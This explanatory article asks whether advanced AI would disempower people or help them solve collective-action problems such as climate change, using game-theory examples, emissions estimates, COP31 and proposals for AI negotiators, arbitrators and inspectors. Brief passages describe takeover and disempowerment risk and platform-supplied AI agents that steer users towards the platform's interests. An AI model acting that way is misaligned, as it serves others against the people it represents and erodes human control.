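# Advanced AI as a Cause of Human Disempowerment or a Tool for Collective Action

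## Collective-action problems, human control and the question about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as reasoning, planning, writing and negotiating. Some people expect the most capable systems to help with problems that need many parties to cooperate, such as climate change. Others expect them to weaken or replace the markets, elections and governments through which people shape their own lives, an outcome that researchers call human disempowerment. These expectations are compatible, though people often argue as if they had to choose between them.

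### Ten countries and one atmosphere

A collective-action problem is one where everyone gains if all contribute, but each gains more by leaving it to the others. Suppose the world has ten equal countries, and each can cut its emissions at a cost to itself of $4 billion. Because they share one atmosphere, each cut is worth $1 billion to every country, including the one that made it, for a total benefit of $10 billion.

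If all ten countries cut, each receives 10, pays 4 and ends up 6 ahead. If a country cuts alone, it receives 1, pays 4 and loses 3, so no country wants to go first. If all ten agree to cut and one drops out, that country still receives 1 from each of the other nine and pays nothing, so it ends up with 9 instead of 6. More generally, when *k* countries cut, each of them ends up with *k* − 4 and every other country with *k*. Whatever the others do, a country that switches to cutting adds 1 to its benefits and 4 to its costs, so it is worse off by 3. If all ten governments reason this way, none of them cuts, and each country ends up with 0 instead of 6.

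Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without doing one's share to provide it. It also undermines smaller deals. If five countries cut, each of them gets 1, which is better than nothing, while the five outsiders get 5 each. Any member could raise its own result from 1 to 4 by leaving.

There are three ways to solve this problem. One is technology that lowers the cost of a cut below 1. At a cost of 0.5, a country gains 0.5 even if it cuts alone, so it cuts without any agreement. Lowering the cost from 4 to 2 raises the reward for full cooperation from 6 to 8, but a country cutting alone would still lose 1, so nobody cuts.

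Another solution is an authority that fines countries more than 3 if they don't cut. With a fine of 3.5, a country that drops out of the full agreement gets 9 − 3.5 = 5.5, less than the 6 it gets by staying. Once every country cuts, none pays the fine. This is difficult because someone has to find out which countries have really cut and be able to collect from any that refuse to pay.

The remaining option is a bargain in which the ten countries sign a contract that lapses if anyone stays out. A country deciding whether to sign compares getting 6 with getting 0, since its absence would cancel everyone else's cuts as well. But if one country stays out anyway, the other nine could go ahead without it and get 9 − 4 = 5 each, whereas they get 0 if they let the contract lapse. They will be tempted to go ahead, and the holdout knows it. A self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that each party prefers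 to keep even with no authority above them to enforce it, needs a threat that the others would carry out. It also has to be worth its transaction costs (the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal, and monitoring and enforcing it), which the example sets at zero.

AI could in principle contribute to any of these remedies, by inventing the cheaper technology, serving as the authority or helping the parties bargain. The remedies differ a lot in how much say they leave to people.

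### Olson, Hardin, Ostrom and the climate

The economist Mancur Olson gave the problem its modern form in 1965. Until then, many scholars had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it together. Olson argued that the temptation to free-ride is stronger in larger groups. The example supports this. If the 10 units of benefit from a cut went to two countries instead of ten, each would receive 5 from its own cut, more than the 4 it gives up, and would cut unprompted. He also concluded that in politics, small groups with a lot at stake will organise and get their way against large groups whose members each have little at stake. A coal industry that would bear most of the cost of a cut has more reason to lobby than the millions who would share the benefit.

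*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), an essay on overuse of shared resources, contains the most famous defence of authority. Hardin pictured herders ruining a pasture open to all of them. He thought appeals to conscience would not save it, and recommended "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning rules with penalties that the people subject to them have accepted.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent decades studying real herders, fishers and farmers, and found that they often weren't as trapped as Hardin supposed. Of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems, 18 performed well. Successful groups decided who could use the resource, kept watch on one another, and punished offenders lightly at first and more heavily if they offended again. Ostrom and her colleagues found no group that relied on the threat theorists often assumed, to end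 all cooperation for good after one breach. That is some evidence against contracts that lapse if anyone leaves, at least as a description of what people do when left to themselves.

In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom argued that policies adopted only at a global scale are unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms. She also thought that recommending a single government for global problems was a weak answer, because of free-riding. Countries that leave emissions cuts to others can also leave others to build and fund a global authority. Her alternative was action at many levels at once, from households and cities upwards. Her best evidence, though, comes from small and medium-sized groups whose members could see what their neighbours were taking, whereas the atmosphere has eight billion users.

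Climate change is hard for other reasons too. No world government exists to collect the fine. The harm is delayed, so governments pay now for benefits that arrive decades later. If they value those benefits at half their size, full cooperation in the example is worth 1 to each country instead of 6, and technology has to bring the cost below 0.5 instead of 1. Costs also differ between countries. If one country's cost is 9, perhaps because it depends on coal, the full agreement leaves it with 1 while the others get 6. It can reasonably ask the others to compensate it, but each of them would prefer that another country paid.

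### What it would mean to lose control

Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or influence the outcomes that shape their lives. Much of the term's current use comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, cultures and states could drift away from human interests once they no longer depend on human labour and thought.

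Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence while still living well. Wages might shrink towards zero as a share of the economy while everyone lives comfortably on dividends or state payments and AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to build and for whom. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

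People can disagree about how bad relative disempowerment would be. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential in the economy, even if living standards never fall, but grant that in culture it is not obviously bad in itself. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and safety might accept it, but the worry is that people who have lost their influence can no longer insist on that comfort.

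People have explicit control over institutions when they steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. They also have implicit control, which is harder to see, because institutions cannot run without their work and consent. Suppose one of the ten governments abandons its emission cut against its citizens' wishes. Citizens can use explicit control to vote it out. But the government also needs them to pay taxes, officials to carry out its orders and police who will not side with protesters. This implicit control gives it reason to keep people fairly content between elections, or even where there are none.

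Disempowerment is easy to confuse with more familiar troubles. A useful test is to ask whether people could together reverse a decision they disliked.

Unemployment alone does not meet the definition of disempowerment. If AI took most jobs and voters then taxed its owners to pay everyone an income, people would still have a say in how they are governed. They would lose some implicit control, however, because an employer or a state that no longer needs them has less reason to listen to them. Inequality moves influence from some people to others, but it disempowers the majority only when they can no longer reverse it. Taking advice is not in itself a loss of control either. A minister who always follows an AI system's recommendations may still be in charge, provided that she could refuse and that somebody else could carry out a different plan. If nobody in the ministry understands the policy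 well enough to write another, her right to refuse gives her little control.

International fines pass the test because the ten countries can still meet and abolish them, although a country that must pay 3.5 for failing to cut has lost the freedom to decide for itself.

People may be able to reverse a decision if they all act together, and still fail because each waits for the others. For example, ten companies might all prefer to keep human managers in charge, while each could gain customers by handing decisions to faster AI systems. If the gains and losses are like those of the ten countries, every company hands over its decisions, and the result is one that none of them wanted. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states to face this kind of competitive pressure. Keeping control of AI may therefore itself be a collective-action problem, which AI could either help solve or make worse.

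### Why AI can be both tool and cause

Whether AI solves a problem is a separate question from whether it leaves people in charge, so there are four possible outcomes. In the ten-country world, they might look like this:

| | People can still reverse decisions | People can no longer reverse decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Emissions fall** | AI systems design clean power so cheap that every government buys it, and any government could stop | An AI authority sets and enforces every country's cuts, and nobody is able to repeal them |
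| **Emissions do not fall** | AI systems improve the forecasts, and the ten countries go on waiting for one another | AI systems run the economies and ministries, and burn whatever fuel is cheapest |

AI can be both a tool for collective action and a cause of human disempowerment, and a single system may be both. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, expresses hope for AI tools that find deals human negotiators would miss and check impartially whether the parties keep them. It also warns that a group with better negotiating and forecasting tools than everyone else could use them to gain an illegitimate advantage or, in the extreme case, seize power. The guide's guess is that the tools would prevent harm more often than they caused it, because few people are truly malicious. Even if such people are rare, a power grab takes only a few of them. The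 guide concludes that the tools should be widely available. It also suggests that getting verification tools a few months earlier might let countries or companies agree on safety commitments before anyone built a dangerous AI system.

The possibility that AI neither solves the problem nor displaces anyone deserves more attention than it usually gets. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 8,500 academic publications and concludes that AI has vast potential to speed up research on sustainability. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, paid for part of the work and employs two of the co-authors. A more accurate forecast of the damage does not by itself change a country's payoffs, which are 9 for dropping out and 6 for staying in. Galaz and colleagues also report that researchers still disagree about whether AI will use more energy than it saves.

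*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is an early statement of the double question, by one of the first writers to treat advanced AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in this book chapter that people underestimate both the good and the bad effects of AI because they think of intelligence as what separates a professor from an average person, when the difference that matters is the one between humans and mice. He also argued that humanity must bring every extinction risk close to zero to survive for a very long time, and that human institutions have never been that competent. He therefore saw minds smarter than ours as the way out, but also as "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". The chapter has no experiments or statistics to support these arguments, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He called AI the hardest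 global risk to discuss because there are no past cases to count. Unlike people who want better tools for treaties, he looked to a greater intelligence to do what human cooperation could not, which leaves open how much people would still decide.

Much of what was speculation in 2008 is now ordinary. As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In 2025, Galaz and colleagues already cited breakthroughs that AI had helped produce in mathematics, the life sciences and protein structure prediction. The software work matters most to the question of who still needs human workers, because until recently employers had to hire people to do it.

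## Whether cheaper technology from AI would solve climate change

People who expect AI to solve climate change may mean that it will make emission cuts cheaper, or that it will help countries agree to make them. Cheaper technology could make agreement unnecessary, but in the ten-country example this happens only if the cost falls below 1. Halving it from 4 to 2 would not change any country's choice. Evidence that AI lowers costs is therefore not enough to show that it would solve climate change, which also depends on how far costs fall and who gains by paying them.

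### The claim that AI will fix the climate

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the boldest version of the claim. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, quoted by the technology writer Siegler, listed "fixing the climate" among triumphs that will "eventually become commonplace", along with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics. He reasoned that intelligence supplies ideas and energy supplies the ability to carry them out. In June 2025, his essay *The Gentle Singularity* predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both of these and "good governance", he wrote, people could in theory have anything else (the passage is reproduced by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Altman mentioned governance in brackets, but it may be the larger part of the problem for climate change.

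Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, reached a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point. In October 2024, an interviewer asked him whether the world could meet both AI's energy needs and its climate goals. According to ITPro, he replied that the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Schmidt assumes that collective action will fail with or without AI, in which case restricting data centres gives up a possible solution and gains little. He has also said, "We don't know what AI will deliver" (Fortune, 2025).

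Schmidt and Altman both have a financial interest in this argument. Marcus's *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change* points to Schmidt's large stake in companies that build AI. Altman has invested in Helion, a nuclear fusion startup. These interests are a good reason to check the two men's premises, but they don't make the premises false.

For the optimists to be right, AI has to find ways of cutting emissions that are much cheaper than today's, and cheap enough that most countries want them whatever other countries do. Firms and households then have to adopt them quickly, which often means scrapping equipment that still works. The resulting emissions cuts also have to exceed the emissions from AI's own data centres and from any economic growth that AI brings. Schmidt's argument also depends on slowing AI down doing little for the climate.

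Nobody can yet test what inventions AI will make in the 2030s. Researchers can estimate what the uses they already know about would achieve.

### An estimate for electricity, food and cars

The most detailed estimate, in *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025), is that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035. (CO2 equivalent counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) The estimate covers electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles such as cars. The cut would be 12% to 20% of the about 27 billion tonnes these sectors emitted in 2023.

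New products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues drew such a curve for each sector based on how similar technologies had spread. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon product is, each on a five-step scale. Each of the 125 possible combinations of ratings corresponds to a market share on the curve. To estimate AI's effect, they judged how far it would improve the ratings by 2035 and read off the new share. For electricity and cars, they also estimated how much more use AI could get out of the same equipment.

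| Sector | What AI does in the estimate | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes a year | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecasts supply and demand, so that solar and wind deliver up to 20% more power | 1.8 | Grid operators and power companies |
| Meat and dairy | Finds substitutes that taste better and, in the most ambitious scenario, cost no more than the originals | 0.9 to 3.0 | Shoppers |
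| Light road vehicles | Organises shared rides, and makes electric cars cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5 to 0.6 | Drivers |

Meat and dairy account for almost all of the gap between the low estimate of 3.2 billion tonnes and the high estimate of 5.4 billion. Without AI, Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to take 8% to 14% of that market by 2035. With AI, they expect 18% to 33%, or 27% to 50% in the most ambitious scenario. Replacing half the market in nine years would be an extraordinary change in what people eat. For food and cars combined, 1.4 billion tonnes of the low estimate and 3.6 billion of the high estimate depend on consumers changing what they buy or how they travel.

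The electricity figure seems more plausible because grid operators save money when they waste less wind power. Even in electricity, though, Stern and colleagues expect AI to have a minimal effect on the adoption of solar and wind power, since both are already so cheap and attractive.

The weakest point is the ratings, which are judgements about what AI will have done by 2035. The curve turns them into percentages that look more exact than they are. Outsiders can get the underlying data only on request. The estimate is still an improvement on earlier ones from Microsoft with PwC and from Google with BCG, since Microsoft and Google sell AI.

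Stern and colleagues also measure AI's saving against a future that builds on the climate pledges governments have announced, so it comes on top of cuts that governments may fail to make. They don't expect markets to deliver the savings unaided, and call for an "active state" that pays for research, offers incentives and regulates data centres. Their optimism therefore depends on politics, but mostly on national policy, which is easier to agree on than a treaty. A government can subsidise better grid software because its own citizens will get cheaper power.

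### Data centres, growth and rebound effects

Stern and colleagues compare these savings with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year of extra emissions from data centres. Even with the lowest savings, 3.2 billion tonnes, and the highest extra emissions, 1.6 billion tonnes, the net saving is 1.6 billion tonnes a year.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, forecasts even lower emissions from data centres. Its 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, projects that they will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity. Stern and colleagues' figures are higher partly because they assumed that each unit of electricity would cause the same emissions in 2035 as in 2022. They also assumed faster growth than the IEA did. The base case and the rapid-expansion "lift-off" case in the IEA's 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, both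 fall between the low and middle scenarios in *Green and intelligent*. The IEA has since kept its central projection for electricity demand close to the 2025 one.

The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to nearly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. Coal supplies about 30% of their power. In the United States, developers tired of waiting for a grid connection are planning their own gas plants. Emissions have also risen at companies that advertise AI as a climate tool. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasts the optimism of Altman and Schmidt with recent increases of 48% at Google and 29% at Microsoft.

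When something becomes more efficient, it becomes cheaper to use, so people use more of it. Economists call this a rebound effect. Suppose AI cuts the fuel needed per kilometre by 20%, and people respond by driving 10% further. Fuel use falls to 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of what it was, so the saving is 12% instead of 20%. If they drive 25% further, they use as much fuel as before.

AI's own electricity use shows how growth in demand can outweigh gains in efficiency. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. More people are using AI, and for more demanding tasks such as video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

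Stern and colleagues leave rebound effects out of their estimates. They note that some could be helpful, for example if the saved energy were used to capture carbon. Their figure for shared rides seems especially likely to be affected by this omission, because cheap shared cars may attract people who would otherwise have taken the bus.

The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of what the world's consumers use, "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome". It also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4%. With the full savings, energy use would be between about 2% lower and 1% higher than it would otherwise have been, depending on how much growth AI causes. If the savings never arrive, it could be 4% higher. These totals are approximate because the percentages use slightly different measures of energy,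 and the effect on emissions depends on how clean the energy is. The range still explains why, as Galaz and colleagues reported, researchers disagree about whether AI will use more energy than it saves.

The savings may come slowly. Energy companies told the IEA that their largest barrier to using AI is a lack of digital skills. Much of their equipment is not digital enough, and open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. More capable AI might remove some of these obstacles, for instance by doing the work of the missing specialists, but it can't install sensors in an old substation by itself. The IEA also finds that energy policy and energy technology affect demand much more than growth from AI does.

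### COP31 as a test

Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, launched an AI pledge on 16 November 2026 at COP31, the UN climate summit in Antalya. According to Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026), the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments, while negotiators were still deadlocked that day over finance, fossil fuels and adaptation.

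COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* calls for cleaner power for data centres, better reporting of AI's environmental impact, and money to help poorer countries use AI for climate action. Its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations", though governments that want to go further can tick boxes in an annex. These terms made the pledge easy to sign, but eNCA's *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31* (2026) reported that only ten countries were among the first endorsers. The United States, China, the European Union, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia were not among them. The ITU (2026) plans to track progress every year until 2030, which may embarrass some signatories, but countries face no other penalty for ignoring the pledge.

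The main negotiations went worse, ending on 22 November, two days late, without the political agreement the hosts had wanted. The EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported, lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Nearly 200 countries decide by consensus at these summits, so any one can block a deal. The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) describes a clash between the EU and Saudi Arabia over the future of coal, oil and gas.

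Who caused the collapse is disputed. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. Countries settled 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. However, Carbon Brief judged the results on workers and on support after climate disasters fairly limited or procedural. Countries did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

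Cheaper technology would ease some of these disputes. If clean power cost less, rich countries would pay less to help poor ones build it. Cheaper clean power would do much less to ease the dispute over adaptation, because it would not lower the cost of flood defences.

Cheaper technology could make matters worse for oil exporters. The ten-country example assumes that every country gains from every cut, but a country that depends on selling oil loses customers when others stop burning it. Saudi Arabia has more reason to resist a deal if the alternatives to oil are good. But its consent matters only for a treaty, and it can't prevent India or Germany from buying solar panels that are cheaper than imported fuel.

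Something like this happened in Antalya. The hosts wanted a global target for electrification, which means replacing diesel cars, gas heating and the like with electric versions. The target was part of the pact, so it was lost when the pact failed. Outside the negotiations, around 80 countries pledged that electricity would supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. The pledge has not yet been met, but countries were able to make it without Saudi Arabia.

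COP31 is evidence for Schmidt's premise that the world is badly organised for climate action, and against the idea that enthusiasm for AI brings governments closer to agreement on emissions. It can't show that Schmidt's bet will succeed, nor can it refute Altman's predictions, which are about the 2030s and later.

### Better forecasts without a treaty

AI already helps people live with a warmer climate, most clearly through weather forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and in that year's Atlantic season a Google DeepMind model was among the most accurate at predicting where storms would go. Earlier warnings give cities more time to evacuate. Stern and colleagues cite a similar Google service that warns of floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries.

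None of this required countries to bargain. A government that uses a better forecast protects its own citizens even if its neighbours do nothing and every climate summit fails, and it can't rely on its neighbours' evacuations to protect them instead.

Adaptation is also limited, because a warning helps only people who can afford somewhere to go and a way to get there. It can even weaken the case for cutting emissions. If adaptation halved the damage from climate change, each cut would be worth half as much, and technology would have to become even cheaper before any country would cut emissions on its own. Forecasts prevent only a small part of the damage, so this effect is probably small for now.

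### Whether the obstacle is technology or politics

Many critics of Altman think he has misidentified the obstacle to solving climate change. Temple (2024) called the promise to fix the climate one "that no one is in a position to make" and argued that it misunderstands the problem, because technological breakthroughs alone can't solve global warming. This argument has some support, since solar and wind power are already cheap, yet data centres still get more than half their power from coal and gas.

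Old equipment is part of the explanation. Suppose electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour from a new solar farm and $70 from a new coal plant. Anyone building a new plant would choose solar. But the owner of an existing coal plant has already paid for it, and may need only $30 per megawatt-hour for fuel and wages. That plant keeps running until solar power costs less than $30 or a government closes it. More progress would therefore help, even though new solar is already cheaper than new coal in this example. Technology is also less complete than the critics imply. Stern and colleagues, citing the IEA, write that a large part of the cuts needed for net-zero emissions by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations.

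The best reply to the critics is that cheap technology can change politics. Solar electricity was once very expensive. As it became cheaper, governments could promise more at less cost, and manufacturers, installers and households with rooftop panels lobbied them to do so. The electrification target in Antalya had backers who cared about energy security as well as emissions. But this history also supports the critics, because some political action had to come first. Governments such as Germany's and China's subsidized solar panels long before solar power could compete, which helped make the panels cheap. A new material discovered by AI may need the same long-term support before it is worth buying.

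How far cheaper technology can replace international agreement depends on what the buyer gets besides a better climate. Solar panels also provide electricity, so cutting emissions with them can save money, and then even a country that cares nothing about the climate will do it. But a country that pays to remove carbon dioxide from the air receives only its own share of the climate benefit, so it won't act alone unless the cost is below the value of that share. As the cost falls, a very large country would reach that point sooner than a small one because its share is larger. Even if AI made carbon removal ten times cheaper, most countries might still wait for others to act.

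AI lowers costs for fossil fuels as well as for clean energy. An oil company can use it to find deposits and drill more cheaply, and the estimate by Stern and colleagues leaves out all such effects on polluting industries. If oil gets cheaper as fast as its rivals do, the lower prices give buyers no new reason to switch. Opponents of climate policy can also use AI to draft legal challenges, answer public consultations and tailor advertisements to individual voters. Supporters can do the same, but if Olson was right about small groups with a lot at stake, the coal industry has more reason to pay for this work.

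## How AI might help people bargain, monitor and enforce agreements

Countries still have to agree on who will pay for a technology whose only benefit to its buyer is a share of a better climate. AI might help them reach and keep such agreements. This hope rests on four premises: many collective failures come from transaction costs, AI lowers those costs, lower costs lead to agreements that people would not otherwise make, and those agreements serve the public. The reasoning goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people could settle disputes over pollution among themselves if transaction costs were low enough.

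### Coase's polluter and neighbour

Suppose smoke from a workshop does $500 of damage a year to a neighbour, and a filter would cost the workshop $300 a year. If the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the workshop buys the filter, because the neighbour would want at least $500 to put up with the smoke. If the law allows the smoke, the neighbour can offer the workshop $400 to fit the filter, which leaves each of them $100 better off. The workshop fits the filter under either law, but the law determines who pays for it.

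If the filter cost $700, the smoke would continue under either law. A neighbour with a right to clean air would sell permission to pollute for between $500 and $700. Coase's bargain therefore avoids the larger cost, which sometimes means the pollution continues.

A deal to install the $300 filter would create $200 of value. If the law allows the smoke and the deal requires $250 worth of lawyers, engineers and inspections, the two sides won't make it. If AI did the same work for $20, they would have $180 to share.

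### A market of AI delegates

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, extends this idea to whole cities. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI delegate with enough information about their wishes to negotiate for them. If a delivery truck might drive down a street where a child has asthma, the family's delegate quotes a high price for the diesel fumes, and the truck's delegate compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the price falls to zero.

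No council could write a rule this detailed, and nobody would hire a lawyer over a few pence of pollution. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, uses Krier's truck as an example in *Scaling Trust* (2026), its plan for software that lets AI agents make and check agreements securely. The programme has nearly £50 million from ARIA. ARIA expects to open the programme's test site, a small economy in which AI agents will trade and run organisations, in early 2027.

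*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that costs might fall sharply because AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. An agent's time costs little, so one agent can hold many negotiations at once and start them long before a person would think it worth the effort.

When AI makes an action easier for each person, it can make things harder for everyone else. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When applicants can use AI to write them with little effort, employers receive far more and have more trouble choosing. Firms may also respond to better-informed shoppers by making their prices more confusing. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall.

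A reader of Krier's essay pointed out in a comment on the Cosmos Institute's site that some transaction costs are also useful, because people show what they really want by accepting them. A government shows that it cares about the outcome of a summit by sending its best diplomats for two weeks, but not by submitting a thousand AI-written amendments.

### Delegates and a neutral mediator

In a climate negotiation, each government would give its delegate background papers and answer questions about what it wants. The delegates would then talk to a mediator, an AI system run by someone all the governments trust, and could tell it things they would not tell one another. The mediator would search for terms that everyone might accept. The delegates would take its proposal back to their governments, which would decide whether to sign.

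In the original example, full cooperation leaves the coal-dependent country with 1 and each of the others with 6. The coal country's government knows that its parliament will reject anything below 3, but if it admits this openly, the others will offer exactly 3. It can instead tell the mediator privately, and the other governments can privately admit that they would pay up to 0.5 each. The mediator then proposes that each of the nine pay 0.3, which leaves the coal country with 3.7 and each of the others with 5.7.

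Human mediators already do this, but AI could do it for far more issues at once. Climate talks can pack more than 120 agenda items into a few days, with over 100,000 pages for delegates to read, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*. Small delegations would gain most from help with reading. The founders of a company that sells such a tool wrote the article, and they see misalignment, more than disagreement, as the growing problem in diplomacy. The failure of the Antalya pact at COP31 in November 2026 is evidence against that view. The EU and Saudi Arabia clashed there because they wanted different things, which better summaries of their positions would not have changed.

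Delegates can also misjudge what their owners want. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to happen more often when people care about many things. Someone selling a house mostly weighs price against speed, whereas a buyer may care about schools, commuting, safety and many other things. A government signing a climate treaty, like the buyer, has many concerns to weigh.

Who supplies the agents also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring themselves from agents that a platform provides, which may steer users towards whatever benefits the platform. Many of the ten countries would have to rent their delegates from a foreign company, perhaps one based in a country on the other side of the negotiation.

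### Automated arbitration

A treaty also needs a way to settle disputes about who has kept it. An AI arbitrator would read the treaty before anyone signs and tell the parties how it interprets each term, so that they can fix unclear ones. If a dispute arose, it would collect documents and meter readings, question both sides, and consider how the case would be decided under precedent and under each party's view of fairness. It would issue a ruling and explain its reasons. A party that disagreed could pay a small fee for a second review, or a larger one for a review by human judges.

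The parties could let the ruling take effect automatically. Suppose each of the ten countries puts 3.5 into an account outside its control, and the arbitrator pays this money to the others if that country stops cutting. This deters cheating just as the fine did in the original example, but nobody has to collect money from an unwilling government.

The hard part is getting countries to pay the deposit, because a country that never signs pays nothing and still gets 9 if the other nine go ahead. Arbitration makes members more likely to keep a treaty but does little to make outsiders join.

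AI agents may need such contracts even more than people do. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats bare promises between agents as unreliable, since anyone can start or shut down an agent at will and the agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. Samuele Marro and his team, whom ARIA interviewed for *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, study whether agents that distrust one another can write and follow their own contracts.

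### Confidential monitoring

Governments may refuse inspections that would reveal industrial or military secrets. An AI inspector could report a single answer and then have its memory erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what she had seen.

Two countries would first agree on a question, such as whether the steel plants on a list emitted more than a certain amount this year. They would both examine the inspector's software and run it on hardware that neither could secretly alter. The inspector would read fuel purchases, production records and meter data, ask for anything missing, and compare the results with satellite images. It would give both countries its answer, tell them how good its access had been, and then delete the data. ARIA hopes that cryptography can provide proof of the deletion.

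The accuracy this requires depends on the fine. A country gains 3 by secretly dropping its cut. Let *F* be the fine, *p* the chance that the inspector catches a cheat, and *q* the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest country. An honest country's expected payoff is 6 − *qF* and a cheat's is 9 − *pF*, so a country does better by being honest if (*p* − *q*) × *F* is more than 3. With a fine of 3.5, an inspector that catches 95% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of honest countries is just accurate enough, because 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15. If it wrongly accuses 10%, the result is 2.975 and a country does better by cheating. A larger fine would allow a less accurate inspector, but each wrongful accusation would do more harm to an honest country.

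The inspector also has to know that its evidence is real. A government that wants to cheat can use AI to produce years of consistent false records, or it can leave a plant off the list. A good inspector would need its own sensors, and perhaps robots that can visit a site. It would also need a way to tell whether someone had tampered with a sensor. ARIA is funding research on this, but the security that a treaty between rivals would need does not exist yet.

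Secrecy is a smaller obstacle to monitoring carbon dioxide emissions than to monitoring weapons, because outsiders can estimate much of a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. Confidential inspection might matter more for an agreement to limit AI development, because the evidence is inside data centres and companies guard it closely.

### Why bargaining can fail even when it costs nothing

In the original ten-country example, the countries failed to cooperate even though transaction costs were already zero. So the first premise leaves out an important part of the problem, and the third premise, that easier bargaining leads to new agreements, needs more support than Coase's example gives it.

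Private information is one obstacle to agreement. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what a deal is worth to themselves and can't be sure in advance that it is worthwhile. They proved that if both can walk away and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes ahead.

To see why, suppose the law allows the workshop's smoke, only the workshop knows that the filter costs $300, and only the neighbour knows that the damage is $500. The workshop has a reason to overstate its cost, and the neighbour has a reason to understate the damage. If a mediator charged the neighbour the workshop's stated cost, $300, and paid the workshop the neighbour's stated damage, $500, neither side could improve its own price by lying. But the mediator would lose $200, the entire gain from the deal. Myerson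 and Satterthwaite showed that any procedure that completes every worthwhile deal must lose money on average.

The loss can be modest. If the cost and the damage are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, the best procedure that pays for itself completes a deal only when the damage exceeds the cost by at least $250. The workshop and its neighbour are $200 apart, so they would not reach a deal. About 44% of worthwhile deals would fail this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the total value would be lost.

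AI could reduce this loss by making some information less private. A confidential inspector could check what the filter costs. ARIA also points out that AI agents could let one another read their code, which would make bluffing harder. But the workshop's owner can still lie to his own delegate before the negotiation starts, and an inspector can't check how much a government cares about a stable climate.

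Large groups also face a free-rider problem. If there are 50 households instead of one neighbour, and each suffers $10 of damage, they can split the cost of the filter so that each pays $6 and gains $4. But a household that leaves the others to pay gains $10, so a delegate that faithfully serves its owner will free-ride.

Krier writes that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition in a nanosecond and demand a single price from a polluting factory. That would work if the residents had the right to refuse the pollution, because each would get money for joining. If the factory had the right to pollute, the residents would have to raise money to pay it to pollute less, and each would prefer to stay out and let the others pay.

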